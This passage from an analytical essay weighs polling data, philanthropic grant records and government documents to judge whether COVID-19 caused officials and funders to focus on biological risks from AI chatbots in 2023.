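Russia had invaded Ukraine that February. Ipsos' *Nuclear, Biological or Chemical Attack Now Seen as Top Threat* (2022) connected the rise with renewed talk of nuclear attack. The largest increases were in Germany and France, at 19 points each, and Japan, at 17. Worry that their own country would enter an armed conflict also rose, by 22 points among Germans and 23 among Japanese. Worry about the three weapons had risen before, from 66 per cent in 2016 to 71 in 2017, when North Korea tested a nuclear bomb. People answering this question seem to think mainly of nuclear weapons.

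Chapman's question is only about biological weapons, but it has a similar problem, since "biological warfare" suggests an army more than a lone attacker with a chatbot. In its 2022 survey, Chapman added a question about Russia using nuclear weapons, which 59.6 per cent of Americans feared. Since January 2021, fear of North Korea using nuclear weapons had risen 8.1 points, and fear of the United States being drawn into another world war had risen 7.7. Fear of biological warfare had risen 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

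The rise is clearer over a longer period. From 2019 to 2025, fear of biological warfare rose 5.7 points, with a margin of error of about 4.8, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Over the same six years, fear of a world war rose 3.3 points, fear of North Korean nuclear weapons 4.9 and fear of Iranian ones 7.9. Fear of a pandemic rose only 2.4 points, ignoring the change in wording. Fear of biological warfare rose about as much as the fears of war, and more than the fear of disease.

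Christopher Bader, who helps run the Chapman survey, grouped the fear of biological warfare with fears of war. In Popular Science's *Corrupt government officials, illness among the biggest fears of 2024* (2024), he counted six fears of war and terrorism in that year's top ten and attributed them to recent world events. The count reaches six only if it includes biological warfare.

COVID-19 may still have had a lasting effect. Living through the pandemic may have made biological war easier to imagine, and so more frightening, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Polls that track national averages cannot separate this effect from an ordinary fear of war. A survey of the same people in 2019, 2021 and 2022 could at least show whether those most frightened by the pandemic were also the ones who later came to fear biological weapons.

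The pandemic left people more worried about disease. In 2025, 60 per cent still saw an epidemic in their own country as a real threat, 9 points more than in 2019. Tversky and Kahneman's account of a temporary rise in fear describes most of what happened, but not this remaining increase. This background worry could make a warning about chatbots and viruses easier to believe, even if it produced no demand for action.

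### Fears on a list and fears people raise themselves

Like the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed, respondents to the Chapman and Ipsos polls were reacting to a danger that the pollster had named, and it is easy to agree that such a danger is frightening. In 2022, for example, 10.6 per cent of Chapman's respondents said that they were afraid or very afraid of zombies. This is a reason not to treat 52 per cent as the share of Americans who want the government to do something about biological weapons, though a change from one survey to the next can still mean something.

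For the same reason, if pollsters asked only whether people feared biological weapons made with AI, the result would be hard to interpret. About half of Americans already fear biological warfare when nobody mentions AI, so a result of 50 or 60 per cent would reveal little about how much AI adds to that fear. It would be better to ask half the sample about biological weapons and the other half about biological weapons made with AI's help, then compare the two. With 500 people in each half and Chapman's design effect, only a difference of more than about 7 points would be statistically significant. To find out whether people think of the danger unprompted, pollsters would also have to begin with an open question, like the one O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers.

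Polls show that the public became worried about AI, but mostly for reasons other than biological risk. In 2022, 27.6 per cent of Chapman University's respondents feared computers replacing people at work. In 2025 the university changed the question to AI replacing people at work, and 49.2 per cent were afraid, nearly as many as feared biological warfare. In a 2025 Ipsos poll, 62 per cent saw a real threat of an AI-based defence system escaping human control and threatening humanity, slightly more than saw a real threat of an epidemic.

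In 2026, fears about AI entered Chapman's top ten for the first time. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), AI harming the political process came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy came seventh. Fears about AI's effects on the environment, jobs and personal relationships were in the top 25. Marketplace described no fear that combined AI with disease. Respondents could react only to the items Chapman gave them, so this doesn't show that they were unconcerned about AI-made weapons. But the choice of items is a rough guide to what survey researchers thought people worried about, and the strong reactions to the items on politics and the economy suggest that the researchers were right about those.

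The same survey found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. At the AI companies, by contrast, some of the most prominent warnings came from people who worked with the models every day and had seen the results of tests by specialists.

### Did the public lead officials or follow them?

Surveys show no sign that public fear was growing when officials began to speak about AI and biology, as it should have been if the public had pushed them to act. Worry about epidemics had been falling for two years when Ipsos finished its 2022 interviews on 7 October, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In spring 2023, before Amodei testified to the Senate, Chapman found fear of biological warfare down 2 points on the year before. Ipsos interviewed people again between 22 September and 6 October, around the time of Sunak's warning about bioterrorism, and found that worry about an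 attack had dropped 4 points to 71 per cent. The American figure rose one point to 78. Changes this small could be due to chance.

It isn't clear that the public became more afraid after officials' warnings either. Fear of biological warfare rose 3 points between Chapman's 2023 and 2024 surveys, after the warnings by Amodei, Sunak and Harris. But that is within the margin of error, and the war between Israel and Hamas, which began between the surveys, might also have contributed. Fear stayed level in 2025, but Chapman's interviews that year ended about six weeks before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, so any effect of the companies' decisions from then on would appear only in later surveys.

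People in the field thought that most of the public had not noticed the risk. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI education non-profit CivAI, told Gross (2025), in *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats*, that the issue was going unnoticed by most Americans. This was only his impression, and his organisation exists to draw attention to such risks. Gross also quotes Sam Altman, who said of OpenAI's warnings in July 2025, "I think the world is not taking us seriously." Altman may have meant governments more than voters, and a company head has reasons to present himself as more responsible than others. Still, his complaint suggests that OpenAI was not giving in to public pressure.

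Public opinion may still have made it easier for politicians to act on biological risk from AI, even if it didn't prompt them to. Nearly half of Americans feared biological warfare in 2019, so a politician who promised to keep chatbots from helping bioterrorists could expect voters to agree. In Kingdon's terms, the national mood was favourable, but it had been about as favourable before COVID-19, so the pandemic accounts for only a small part of it.

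These polls are evidence against the version of the salience explanation in which a frightened public passed its fear on to politicians. They are much weaker evidence about the few hundred executives, ministers and funders who made the decisions, because a random sample of a thousand adults contains almost none of them. A minister who spent 2020 reading daily death figures could have become more worried about biological weapons even though most voters did not.

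## Whether funders changed their priorities after COVID-19

Philanthropic funders are too few for an opinion poll to measure their views, but they publish their grants and often explain them. If COVID-19 had made them more afraid of biological attack, new donors should have appeared after 2020 or existing donors should have given much more, but there is little sign of either. Open Philanthropy, which paid for much of the policy work described earlier, was funding biosecurity years before the pandemic, and organisations working on the worst biological risks noticed few new donors in 2020. Supporters of effective altruism did come to rate biosecurity more highly, but most of that rise came later than would be expected if vivid memories of the pandemic had caused it.

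### The explanation from earlier priorities

Before COVID-19, some funders had already concluded that pandemics, including engineered ones, were among the world's worst dangers. On this explanation, they applied that judgement to AI in 2023, and the pandemic had little effect on their priorities.

The judgement often rests on longtermism, the view that doing good depends mostly on how our actions affect the very long-term future. Humanity has survived every natural pandemic so far, but somebody might engineer one that it could not survive. Someone who counts all future generations will therefore worry more about a small chance of extinction than about another COVID-19. This argument was as strong in 2015, before COVID-19, as in 2021. Anyone who accepted it was also likely to worry about advanced AI, for much the same reason. When chatbots began to answer questions about viruses, a funder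 with both concerns could pay people it already supported to study the overlap.

Open Philanthropy has worked on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness since 2015, according to its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*. It had long regarded natural pandemics as one of the biggest current risks to global welfare, and thought that the risk from engineered pandemics might grow. It says COVID-19 "strengthened our resolve" to prevent anything worse.

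Those three words are the most direct evidence that the pandemic influenced a major funder, but they aren't evidence of how much. Any funder of pandemic preparedness would be expected to say that the worst pandemic in a century had affected it. The funder's earlier start is easier to check, because it made grants before the pandemic. Open Philanthropy supported the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which Tom Inglesby directs, in October 2016 and again in January 2017. In 2019 it granted the center about $20.2 million over three years. It revised that amount in July 2022, so the original figure may have been somewhat different.

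The 2019 grant paid for policy research, communications and advocacy, and for the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative. The funder was already helping to train biosecurity specialists and bring their arguments to policymakers before the pandemic. Some of the influence that the expert-entry explanation attributes to specialists therefore depended on this earlier funding.

Ordinary supporters of effective altruism also took biosecurity seriously by then. The movement regularly surveys its members on how much priority various causes deserve. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, biosecurity had the fifth-highest average rating, after global poverty, research into which causes matter most, AI risk and climate change. Between 44 and 49 per cent of respondents called it a top or near-top priority.

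### What the grant records show

Open Philanthropy reports more than 120 biosecurity grants worth over $200 million, and the 2019 grant to Johns Hopkins is about a tenth of that $200 million. Its *Science Supporting Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* lists another 16 grants, worth over $36 million, for research on infectious disease and ways to detect and treat it.

The funder later changed its name to Coefficient Giving, and its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* gives higher totals of more than 140 grants and over $260 million. Some of the apparent growth may come from merging the lists of the two older programmes, which together come to at least 136 grants and $236 million. All of these totals cover the programme's whole life, so they cannot show whether spending jumped in 2021.

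A rough comparison over time suggests that biosecurity funding did not keep climbing. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) compiles grants from several funders linked to effective altruism. When a reader asked how spending on catastrophic risks had changed, its compiler looked at Open Philanthropy's published grants and found that funding for AI had grown, while funding for other areas was about the same as in the previous five years or so. Most of those other grants were for biosecurity and related science.

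This was a quick calculation, and the comparison period began around 2020, so an early jump that lasted would look like a flat line. Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy's public database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. The finding still fits poorly with the salience explanation, because if fear of biological catastrophe had driven the funder's choices, biosecurity funding should have grown at least somewhat relative to AI funding.

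The programme's description also changed, in a way that COVID-19 doesn't readily explain. Open Philanthropy's older page began with natural pandemics and described engineered ones as a risk that might grow. Coefficient Giving's newer page describes the aim as guarding against catastrophic biological risks, "especially ones from advanced technology". A funder reacting mostly to COVID-19 would have moved towards natural outbreaks, unless it believed the virus came from a laboratory. Progress in AI and biotechnology is a simpler explanation for the new emphasis. However, two sentences from a funder's website are weak evidence, and staff may have rewritten the page for reasons other than a change in priorities.

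### SoGive expected a crowd of new donors

SoGive, which analyses charities and advises donors, investigated whether COVID-19 was attracting money for work on existential biological risks, meaning those that could destroy humanity. It interviewed one senior person at each of four organisations between 23 June and 4 August 2020.

SoGive expected the pandemic to make it less likely to recommend this work. The reasoning sounds perverse but follows from how effective altruists compare causes. They ask how large a problem is (its scale), how much an effort can achieve (its tractability) and how little others are doing about it (its neglectedness). A simple way to combine these is:

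value of an extra dollar ∝ scale × tractability ÷ money already being spent

COVID-19 could have made a donor more worried about pandemics while also giving them a reason to fund something else. If the pandemic had raised the donor's estimate of the problem's scale by a fifth but tripled the money going to it, an extra dollar would do only 1.2 ÷ 3, or 40 per cent, as much good as before. SoGive thought many more donors would now appreciate the danger and start funding work on it. It also expected some would-be attackers to lose interest, and governments to spend more on preparedness, though not enough.

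SoGive found that COVID-19 had so far done little to change donors' willingness to fund work on existential biological risks, and called this probably the most significant change to its views. It thought the cause was, if anything, slightly more attractive to donors than before, because the problem was about as large and as neglected as ever and governments might be a little more willing to act.

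The four interviewees gave different accounts of the money:

- **Joan Rohlfing of NTI** saw a lot of new attention to biological risks, and large pledges from donors such as Bill Gates and Jack Dorsey. She worried that donors would focus too much on natural outbreaks and overlook engineered pathogens and nuclear war.
- **Catherine Rhodes of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk**, at Cambridge, had seen little sign of a change, although a few funders were starting to think more about existential biological risks.
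- **Megan Palmer of Stanford** had noticed no increase in donations. Her team had tried not to exploit the crisis, and had been too busy advising politicians and companies to raise money.
- **Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security** had seen a "modest uptick" in donors who wanted to give to the COVID-19 response. She doubted that it would turn into a lasting commitment.

Cicero added that the increase at Johns Hopkins came mostly from effective altruists. The pandemic therefore seems to have drawn more money from people who already shared the centre's outlook than from new kinds of donor. COVID-19 probably made many rich people give more to fight disease, but Rohlfing's answer suggests that much of the new money elsewhere went to fighting COVID-19 itself.

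Palmer expected "over-indexing/over-fitting", in which people prepare for a repeat of the last event and neglect risks that look different. She had seen this during the response to the anthrax attacks, when people concentrated on threats from outsiders before they fully understood what had happened. She thought COVID-19 would improve defences against natural disease while deliberate and accidental outbreaks received less attention. SoGive also feared that people might neglect human-made risks, even though it considered them more likely than natural ones and probably deadlier.

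Palmer's warning resembles Kates's finding about flood plains, but she gave it during the pandemic. If she was right, something other than COVID-19 had to draw attention back to deliberate attack.

The interviewees' comments about attackers are stronger evidence that the pandemic raised concern about biological risk. Three of the four said COVID-19 might inspire people to use biological weapons by showing how much disruption a pathogen can cause. Specialists who held that view would have had a new reason to worry about deliberate attacks, even if donors did not respond. But SoGive thought the pandemic had probably also taught some attackers that nobody can control a pandemic once it begins, and judged that the likelihood of existential biological risks had changed little.

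### How far to trust four interviews

Four conversations held within five months of the pandemic declaration cannot show what donors did over the next three years. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, and Johns Hopkins was still partway through a three-year grant from Open Philanthropy that was not up for renewal that summer. Rhodes guessed that the chance for real change might last three to five years, and SoGive wrote that donor interest might still emerge.

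SoGive interviewed organisations that received donations, but no donors. The interviewees therefore had some reason to emphasise a shortage of funding. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, declined to take part, and SoGive could not include a group at Georgetown that it took to be CSET. It interviewed people informally by telephone and let them check the notes before publication. These checks probably made the record more accurate but may also have made it more cautious.

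Yet SoGive had predicted a large increase in funding and wrote that it had been wrong. This makes its finding more credible for mid-2020, when memories of the first lockdowns should have had their strongest effect on donors.

### The late rise among effective altruists

The regular surveys of effective altruists cover a longer period than SoGive's interviews, and they show a clear rise in support for biosecurity:

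| Survey | When people answered | How biosecurity ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Before the pandemic | Fifth-highest average rating |
| 2020 | From November 2020 | About level with climate change, movement building and other existential risks, behind global poverty, AI risk and research into priorities |
| 2022 | November and December 2022 | Close behind global poverty and AI risk |
| 2024 | 2024 | Close behind the same two causes, but rated lower than in 2022 |

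*Please Take the 2020 EA Survey* (Wildeford 2020) announced that the survey had opened on 11 November 2020 and would stay open until the end of the year. By then, respondents had lived with the pandemic for at least eight months. If vivid experience was going to change their priorities, most of the change should already have been visible.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* recorded a small change in priorities. Six per cent of respondents named biosecurity and pandemic preparedness as the top cause, up from 4 per cent in both 2018 and 2019. With 2,166 valid responses, that increase represents about 43 people. Average ratings of biosecurity and similar risks had also risen only slightly since 2018.

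The larger increase came in the next survey, which about 3,000 people answered in November and December 2022. In *EA Survey*, Elsey and Moss describe "quite large inflections upwards" for biosecurity and nuclear security since 2020. They suggest that COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine may have made these causes more visible. They add that a wider effort to promote work on existential risks could be responsible, because several other causes rose over the same two years and AI risk had been rising steadily since 2019.

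Any account that credits COVID-19 has to explain the delay. Perhaps people spent the first year coping with the crisis and only later read about engineered pathogens, met people in the field and thought about what a worse pandemic would involve. This is plausible, but it describes reflection and persuasion more than the mental shortcut that Tversky and Kahneman studied. Specialists could also have done much of the persuading.

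The rating for biosecurity may also have risen because different people were answering. Elsey and Moss found that people who had joined the movement more recently gave higher ratings to almost every cause, after accounting for age, engagement and several other traits. An increase in newcomers would therefore have raised the biosecurity rating even if nobody had changed their mind. Newcomers are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the ratings for climate change and mental health were about the same as in 2018.

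ChatGPT can explain very little of the rise, because OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, when the survey was already under way, and the public warnings about chatbots and disease came in 2023. Biosecurity had therefore become more popular among effective altruists before AI gave them a new reason to worry about it. This is some of the better evidence that the pandemic made people more receptive to the 2023 warnings, although the survey can't separate the effect of the pandemic from that of the war or the movement's growing interest in existential risk.

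Pedersen and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024* that biosecurity's rating had fallen since 2022, while only AI risk and animal welfare had gained. If alarm about AI and biology had made effective altruists more concerned about biology, biosecurity's rating should have risen, though some respondents may have counted AI-assisted biological attacks as a danger from AI. The decline is also consistent with the salience explanation, which predicts that concern would fall as memory of COVID-19 faded, but ratings for climate change, mental health and nuclear security fell too. In 2024, 62 per cent of respondents still called biosecurity a top or near-top priority, well above the 2019 level, so most of the increase seems to have lasted.

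Pedersen and Moss give a somewhat different account, in which most causes peaked in 2020. They attribute the peak partly to COVID-19 and partly to the war in Ukraine, but Russia's full-scale invasion began in 2022, so it cannot have caused a peak in 2020. For biosecurity, it is safer to rely on the earlier report, which describes a large rise after 2020.

### Longtermism explains less than it seems to

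The surveys also complicate the explanation based on earlier priorities. If people cared about biosecurity mainly because of longtermist philosophy, those who cared most should have been strongly longtermist. When Rethink Charity asked people in 2019 to choose a single broad cause, 55 per cent of those who had rated biosecurity a top priority chose the long-term future and catastrophic risks, compared with 85 per cent of those who had rated AI risk a top priority.

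Elsey and Moss found a similar pattern in 2022. People who put the long-term future first, or who were comfortable with long shots that might do enormous good, tended to rate AI risk more highly. These beliefs were much more weakly linked to support for biosecurity. In 2024, Pedersen and Moss found that none of the philosophical ideas they asked about was strongly linked to support for biosecurity.

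Biosecurity evidently also appealed to people who wanted to prevent large numbers of deaths. Their concern did not depend on a theory about future generations, and an actual pandemic could have influenced them more than it influenced committed longtermists. This slightly strengthens the case that COVID-19 changed priorities, at least among the movement's members.

However, a movement's members are a poor stand-in for its funders. In 2020, 82 per cent of respondents were 34 or younger, and few people of that age control large grants. In a follow-up survey in the winter of 2023–24, respondents wanted 23.2 per cent of the movement's resources to go to AI risks and 16.0 per cent to other existential risks. JuanGarcia (2025), in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, calculated that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports work on catastrophic risks, gave about $29 million to AI in 2025,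 nearly twelve times the $2.5 million it gave to biosecurity. The survey's categories don't exactly match the fund's, but the contrast is too great to be explained by different labels.

### Who paid for work on AI and biology

Open Philanthropy was the most visible philanthropic funder when alarm about AI grew in 2023, supporting the fellows, think tanks and advisers that brought AI risks to Washington's attention. It had already worked in biosecurity for eight years, so COVID-19 is not needed to explain its interest in the field.

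Good Ventures' later grants show how closely its interests in AI and biology had become connected. The foundation, which Moskovitz and Tuna use for their giving, lists ten grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness" from September 2024 to March 2025, totaling $23.3 million. Almost a third, $7.4 million, went to SecureBio, which tests AI systems. Another $4.6 million went to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which later added AI to its list of technology priorities.

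Much of the money supported defences that would work against any pandemic. Nearly half of SecureBio's share was for its Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project to detect new pathogens early, and the University of Pretoria received about $750,000 to study far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that can disinfect indoor air. The foundation's labels also don't clearly separate biosecurity from AI. It classed a $2.2 million grant to Global Shield for advocacy on catastrophic risks as AI funding, even though the grant carried the biosecurity tag. A general grant to SecureBio counts as biosecurity even if some of it pays for tests of chatbots. The totals for "AI" and "biosecurity" therefore don't show how much funding went to work on both.

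The pandemic could still have helped Open Philanthropy recruit people to biosecurity. In December 2021, it gave about $540,000 to people who wanted to work or study in the field, according to its *Biosecurity Funding for Individuals*. COVID-19 may well have inspired some of them, as it inspired Steph Guerra. But Open Philanthropy had already paid to develop future biosecurity leaders in 2019, and $540,000 is less than a tenth of what its Johns Hopkins grant provided in an average year.

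A large new source of funding disappeared when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022, just before alarm about AI biological risk began. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a leading donor to effective altruism. Pedersen and Moss suggest that the collapse and related events reduced the money available to the movement and may have affected how members ranked causes. FTX's wealth might have encouraged interest in biosecurity before the bankruptcy, but it cannot have paid for new work after chatbots made AI biological risk a public issue.

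The organizations that began paying for biology work in 2023 were AI companies, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI funded biosecurity in the way Open Philanthropy did. Gryphon began working for them only after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that the new models were the immediate reason for their spending, regardless of how the pandemic had affected their executives' view of the worst case.

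Open Philanthropy would very probably still have been funding biosecurity in 2023 without COVID-19, since it had been doing so for years and had made one of its largest known commitments in 2019. Judging by what SoGive heard in 2020, the pandemic might not have produced replacement funding if Open Philanthropy and a few similar donors had been absent. Earlier priorities explain philanthropic funding better than the pandemic does. The clearest sign of the pandemic's influence is that opinions changed among people who mostly did not control that money.

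## What moved governments

Governments have to explain their decisions in public, so their bills, orders and press releases show which reasons they gave and when. These documents drew on COVID-19 in three ways. Officials cited the pandemic as evidence of the danger and a reason to act, governments copied a body that had worked well in 2020, and politicians attached AI provisions to a pandemic law. In 2021 and 2022, American security documents often cited COVID-19 as a reason to act. When governments began to act on AI and biology in 2023, the pandemic mostly provided a body to copy or a law to add to, and the reasons they gave were about AI.

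### Two warnings before ChatGPT

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, published its final report in March 2021. *Defending America in the AI Era*, the commission's summary of the chapter on new threats, lists five threats, with "AI-enabled biotechnology" last. The commission wrote that COVID-19 had reminded the world of the dangers of a highly contagious pathogen, then warned that AI might let someone engineer a pathogen to be more lethal or to target people with particular genes.

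Here an official body moved directly from the pandemic to AI-designed disease, 20 months before ChatGPT. No other government document from these years fits the salience explanation as well. But the commission recommended little in response. It wanted a broader National Biodefense Strategy, covering threats such as the misuse of genetic data, and public warnings about the Chinese genetics company BGI. Much of the passage is about competition with China. The commission proposed dedicated teams to test AI systems against attack, but no tests of how AI might help someone make a biological weapon. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, was one of the 15 commissioners, so a specialist may have influenced even this passage.

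The second warning came in May 2022 from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. Paul Cruickshank, the editor of the center's publication CTC Sentinel, opened *The Biological Threat* (2022) by noting that a million Americans had died of COVID-19. He argued that it was now essential to reassess biological threats, including the possibility that terrorists would engineer a pandemic.

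In the main article, Gary Ackerman, Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek concluded that the pandemic had barely changed the threat from terrorists. They rated how much different kinds of terrorist group wanted to use biological weapons, and how capable they were, on a five-step scale. They then compared their ratings for late 2019 with ratings that took COVID-19 into account. Most of the ratings that changed moved by one step. Apocalyptic cults became more interested in contagious weapons, but many other groups became less interested because an uncontrollable disease would also kill their own supporters. The ratings were largely the researchers' own judgements, because there are so few cases to study. One database lists more than 200,000 terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019, and only 38 involved biological weapons.

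Ackerman and his colleagues expected COVID-19 to change how officials assessed the threat, perhaps more than it changed the threat itself. Officials who had lived through one pandemic would find the next easier to picture. Those officials might also assume that terrorists wanted such a disaster, and forget that most had reasons not to. This forecast, made six months before ChatGPT was released, matches the salience explanation. Ackerman and his colleagues also recognized that the pandemic could have the opposite effect, since officials who thought their government had handled it well might become complacent.

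AI came up in the same issue for a different reason. Audrey Kurth Cronin, then at American University, argued that cheap tools and growing computing power were making biology accessible to far more people. She thought the most dangerous threats would arise where biology overlapped with other fields, including AI, and she wanted senior officials trained to understand that overlap. Her main example was the drug-discovery software that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had used to design poisons. Her argument was about changes in technology and would have been just as strong without a pandemic.

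### How COVID-19 changed American defence policy

Kosal found in *How COVID-19 is reshaping U.S. national security policy* that the pandemic changed how the American military thought about disease. The Pentagon's budget request for 2022 called COVID-19 the greatest immediate threat to national security, ahead of China. In November 2021 the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, cited the pandemic in a memo telling his department to prepare for natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks. The National Defense Strategy of October 2022 said COVID-19 had shown the damage future biological threats could do, "whether natural or human-made".

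Kosal's account suggests that COVID-19 shifted the Pentagon's attention from engineered weapons toward natural disease, so fear of natural disease may not readily turn into fear of attack. In 2005 the Pentagon had begun developing treatments that would work against many pathogens at once, because it feared that enemies would engineer new ones. After COVID-19 it justified similar work by pointing to new natural diseases. Kosal objected that officials were treating biological weapons as just another kind of outbreak, even though people choose to build and use weapons.

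The military's focus shifted towards natural outbreaks, as one would expect if people mostly prepare for the last disaster, though Austin's memo still included deliberate attacks. This shift seems unlikely to have produced a fear that chatbots would help terrorists.

### Britain's taskforce

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023 and its first funding in April. Foundation models are large, general-purpose AI systems such as those behind ChatGPT. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the taskforce would copy the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's supply of COVID-19 vaccines. The government's reasons were economic growth, better public services, a national capability in AI, and safe and reliable models. The announcement mentioned medicine only as a field that AI could improve.

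In June the UK government chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce and made safety research a main part of its work. Its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, said he would have the "agility and delegated authority" of the 2020 Vaccine Taskforce so that he could make decisions quickly. The government still named no biological danger.

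By September, after the MIT exercise and Amodei's testimony had become public, Sunak was worried about bioterrorism. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists credits reports on the MIT exercise with helping to alert senior policymakers before Britain's AI summit that November. The order of events suggests that Britain first created a body to deal with AI, then settled on biology as a leading danger after specialists had published their warnings.

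COVID-19 therefore influenced how Britain organised its response more than which dangers it looked for. Without the example of the Vaccine Taskforce, the AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, might have taken longer to hire scientists and get access to the companies' models. But that speed would have helped with any danger from AI, so it doesn't explain the attention to biology.

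### The Markey and Budd bills

In July 2023, a week before Amodei testified, Senators Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced two bills on AI and biological threats. One would have required the preparedness office of the US health department to monitor whether AI could help people develop new pathogens, and to report on the risks. Anna Eshoo and Dan Crenshaw, also from opposite parties, also sponsored that bill, according to Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023). The other would have required the department to write a strategy for dealing with misuse of AI.

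Neither senator mentioned COVID-19 in *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2023). They cited growing warnings that AI might help people with little technical knowledge to design biological and chemical weapons. Markey said that the government had "fallen behind before" on the risks of emerging technologies, which sounds more like a reference to earlier technologies than to a disease. Four organisations had endorsed the bill when it was announced, including the biosecurity specialists at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and NTI.

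COVID-19 seems more important two days later, when a Senate committee approved a renewal of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act. Senator Edward Markey had added provisions on AI to the bill, according to his office's *HELP Committee Advances Senator Markey's Provisions to Guard Against Health Risks* (2023). They would require the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to report on the health risks of AI. The health department would have to explain what it had done in response and update its guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

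But Congress passed this pandemic law in 2006 and had last renewed it in 2019. Much of its funding authority was due to run out in 2023, so the renewal would have come up that year even if SARS-CoV-2 had never spread. Markey also used it for provisions on extreme weather and climate change, and COVID-19 is not a plausible reason for his concern about those. When Congress has to renew a law, committee members use the bill to propose measures on whatever they care about at the time.

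The bills made little progress. AIP's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*, a page from a science-policy tracker, lists no Senate action on that bill after its introduction. Markey and Budd reintroduced the strategy bill in February 2025, according to Senator Ted Budd's office (*Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats*, 2025).

Their evidence in 2025 came from AI research and news about chatbots. *Markey, Budd Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats*, from Senator Edward Markey's office, cites a paper on AI-designed toxic compounds, the MIT exercise, and a newspaper report that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had given instructions for a biological attack. Markey's office wrote that the MIT exercise found chatbots could help people without laboratory training develop dangerous viruses, a stronger claim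 than Soice and colleagues made.

### Biden's executive order and Harris's speech

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It defined the models of most concern partly by whether they could make it substantially easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The definition listed powerful hacking second. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

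The order also called for a report to the president on how AI might affect biological risk. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* notes that those preparing it had to consult experts on AI and on weapons of mass destruction, and asks whether ordinary life scientists would be involved too. This choice of advisers suggests the White House saw the danger more as a weapons problem than a public health one.

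The order's most practical biological measure was screening DNA orders. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, describes the resulting rules for federally funded research. Suppliers had to check their customers and the sequences they ordered, report suspicious orders to the FBI and keep records. The rules built on the health department's 2023 guidelines.

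In nearly four years, COVID-19 had not led the government to make screening a condition of research funding. An order about AI introduced that pandemic measure in October, after a pandemic law had been used to make AI policy in July. A defender of the salience explanation could say that the pandemic had already convinced officials that screening was important and that they were waiting for an opportunity, but AI still provided that opportunity.

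Two days after Biden signed the order, Harris spoke at the US embassy in London. She named two profound harms that AI could cause, cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and "AI-formulated bio-weapons" (official transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). She added that people often call these the existential threats of AI, according to Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023).

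LBC's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’ of AI* (2023) reports that Harris then argued that governments should also tackle bias, discrimination and disinformation. She could assume that her audience already knew about the fear of bioweapons, and her main request was that they worry about other harms too. The speech is therefore better evidence that bioweapons had become a standard example by November 2023 than that Harris wanted to make them a priority.

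| Date | Action or warning | Main reasons given | Part played by COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | NSCAI's report | Foreign rivals and engineered pathogens | Reason |
| 2021–22 | US defence documents | Natural and human-made outbreaks | Reason |
| March–June 2023 | Britain's taskforce | Growth, national capability and safety | Organisational model |
| July 2023 | Markey and Budd's two bills | Warnings that AI could help people design weapons | None stated |
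| July 2023 | AI provisions in the pandemic law | The same warnings | Legislative vehicle |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Misuse of powerful models | None evident |
| November 2023 | Harris's speech | Attacks that could endanger millions, and present harms | None evident |

### How much do stated reasons prove?

Politicians had a motive to leave COVID-19 out of their stated reasons, because lockdowns and vaccination rules had divided voters. A senator who feared engineered viruses because of the pandemic might have preferred to talk about terrorists. The pandemic's absence from an announcement is therefore weaker evidence that it had no influence than the absence of a less divisive event would be.

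However, governments mentioned the pandemic when it helped them. Britain presented its taskforce as modelled on a COVID-19 success. The Biden administration cited the pandemic repeatedly in its defence documents of 2021 and 2022, when the pandemic was at least as divisive as in 2023. If officials had thought COVID-19 was their best argument for acting on AI, they would probably have used it more often in 2023.

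### Panic and neglect

Panic and neglect is a pattern in which governments spend on outbreaks while they last and lose interest afterwards. Kosal cites research on three earlier cases in which American officials treated a disease as a security threat: HIV/AIDS, pandemic influenza and the 2003 SARS outbreak. Disease did not remain part of security policy after any of them. For HIV/AIDS and influenza, one reason was that the wider public never accepted the disease as a security threat. Kosal also found no group of Americans who described COVID-19 as a security threat.

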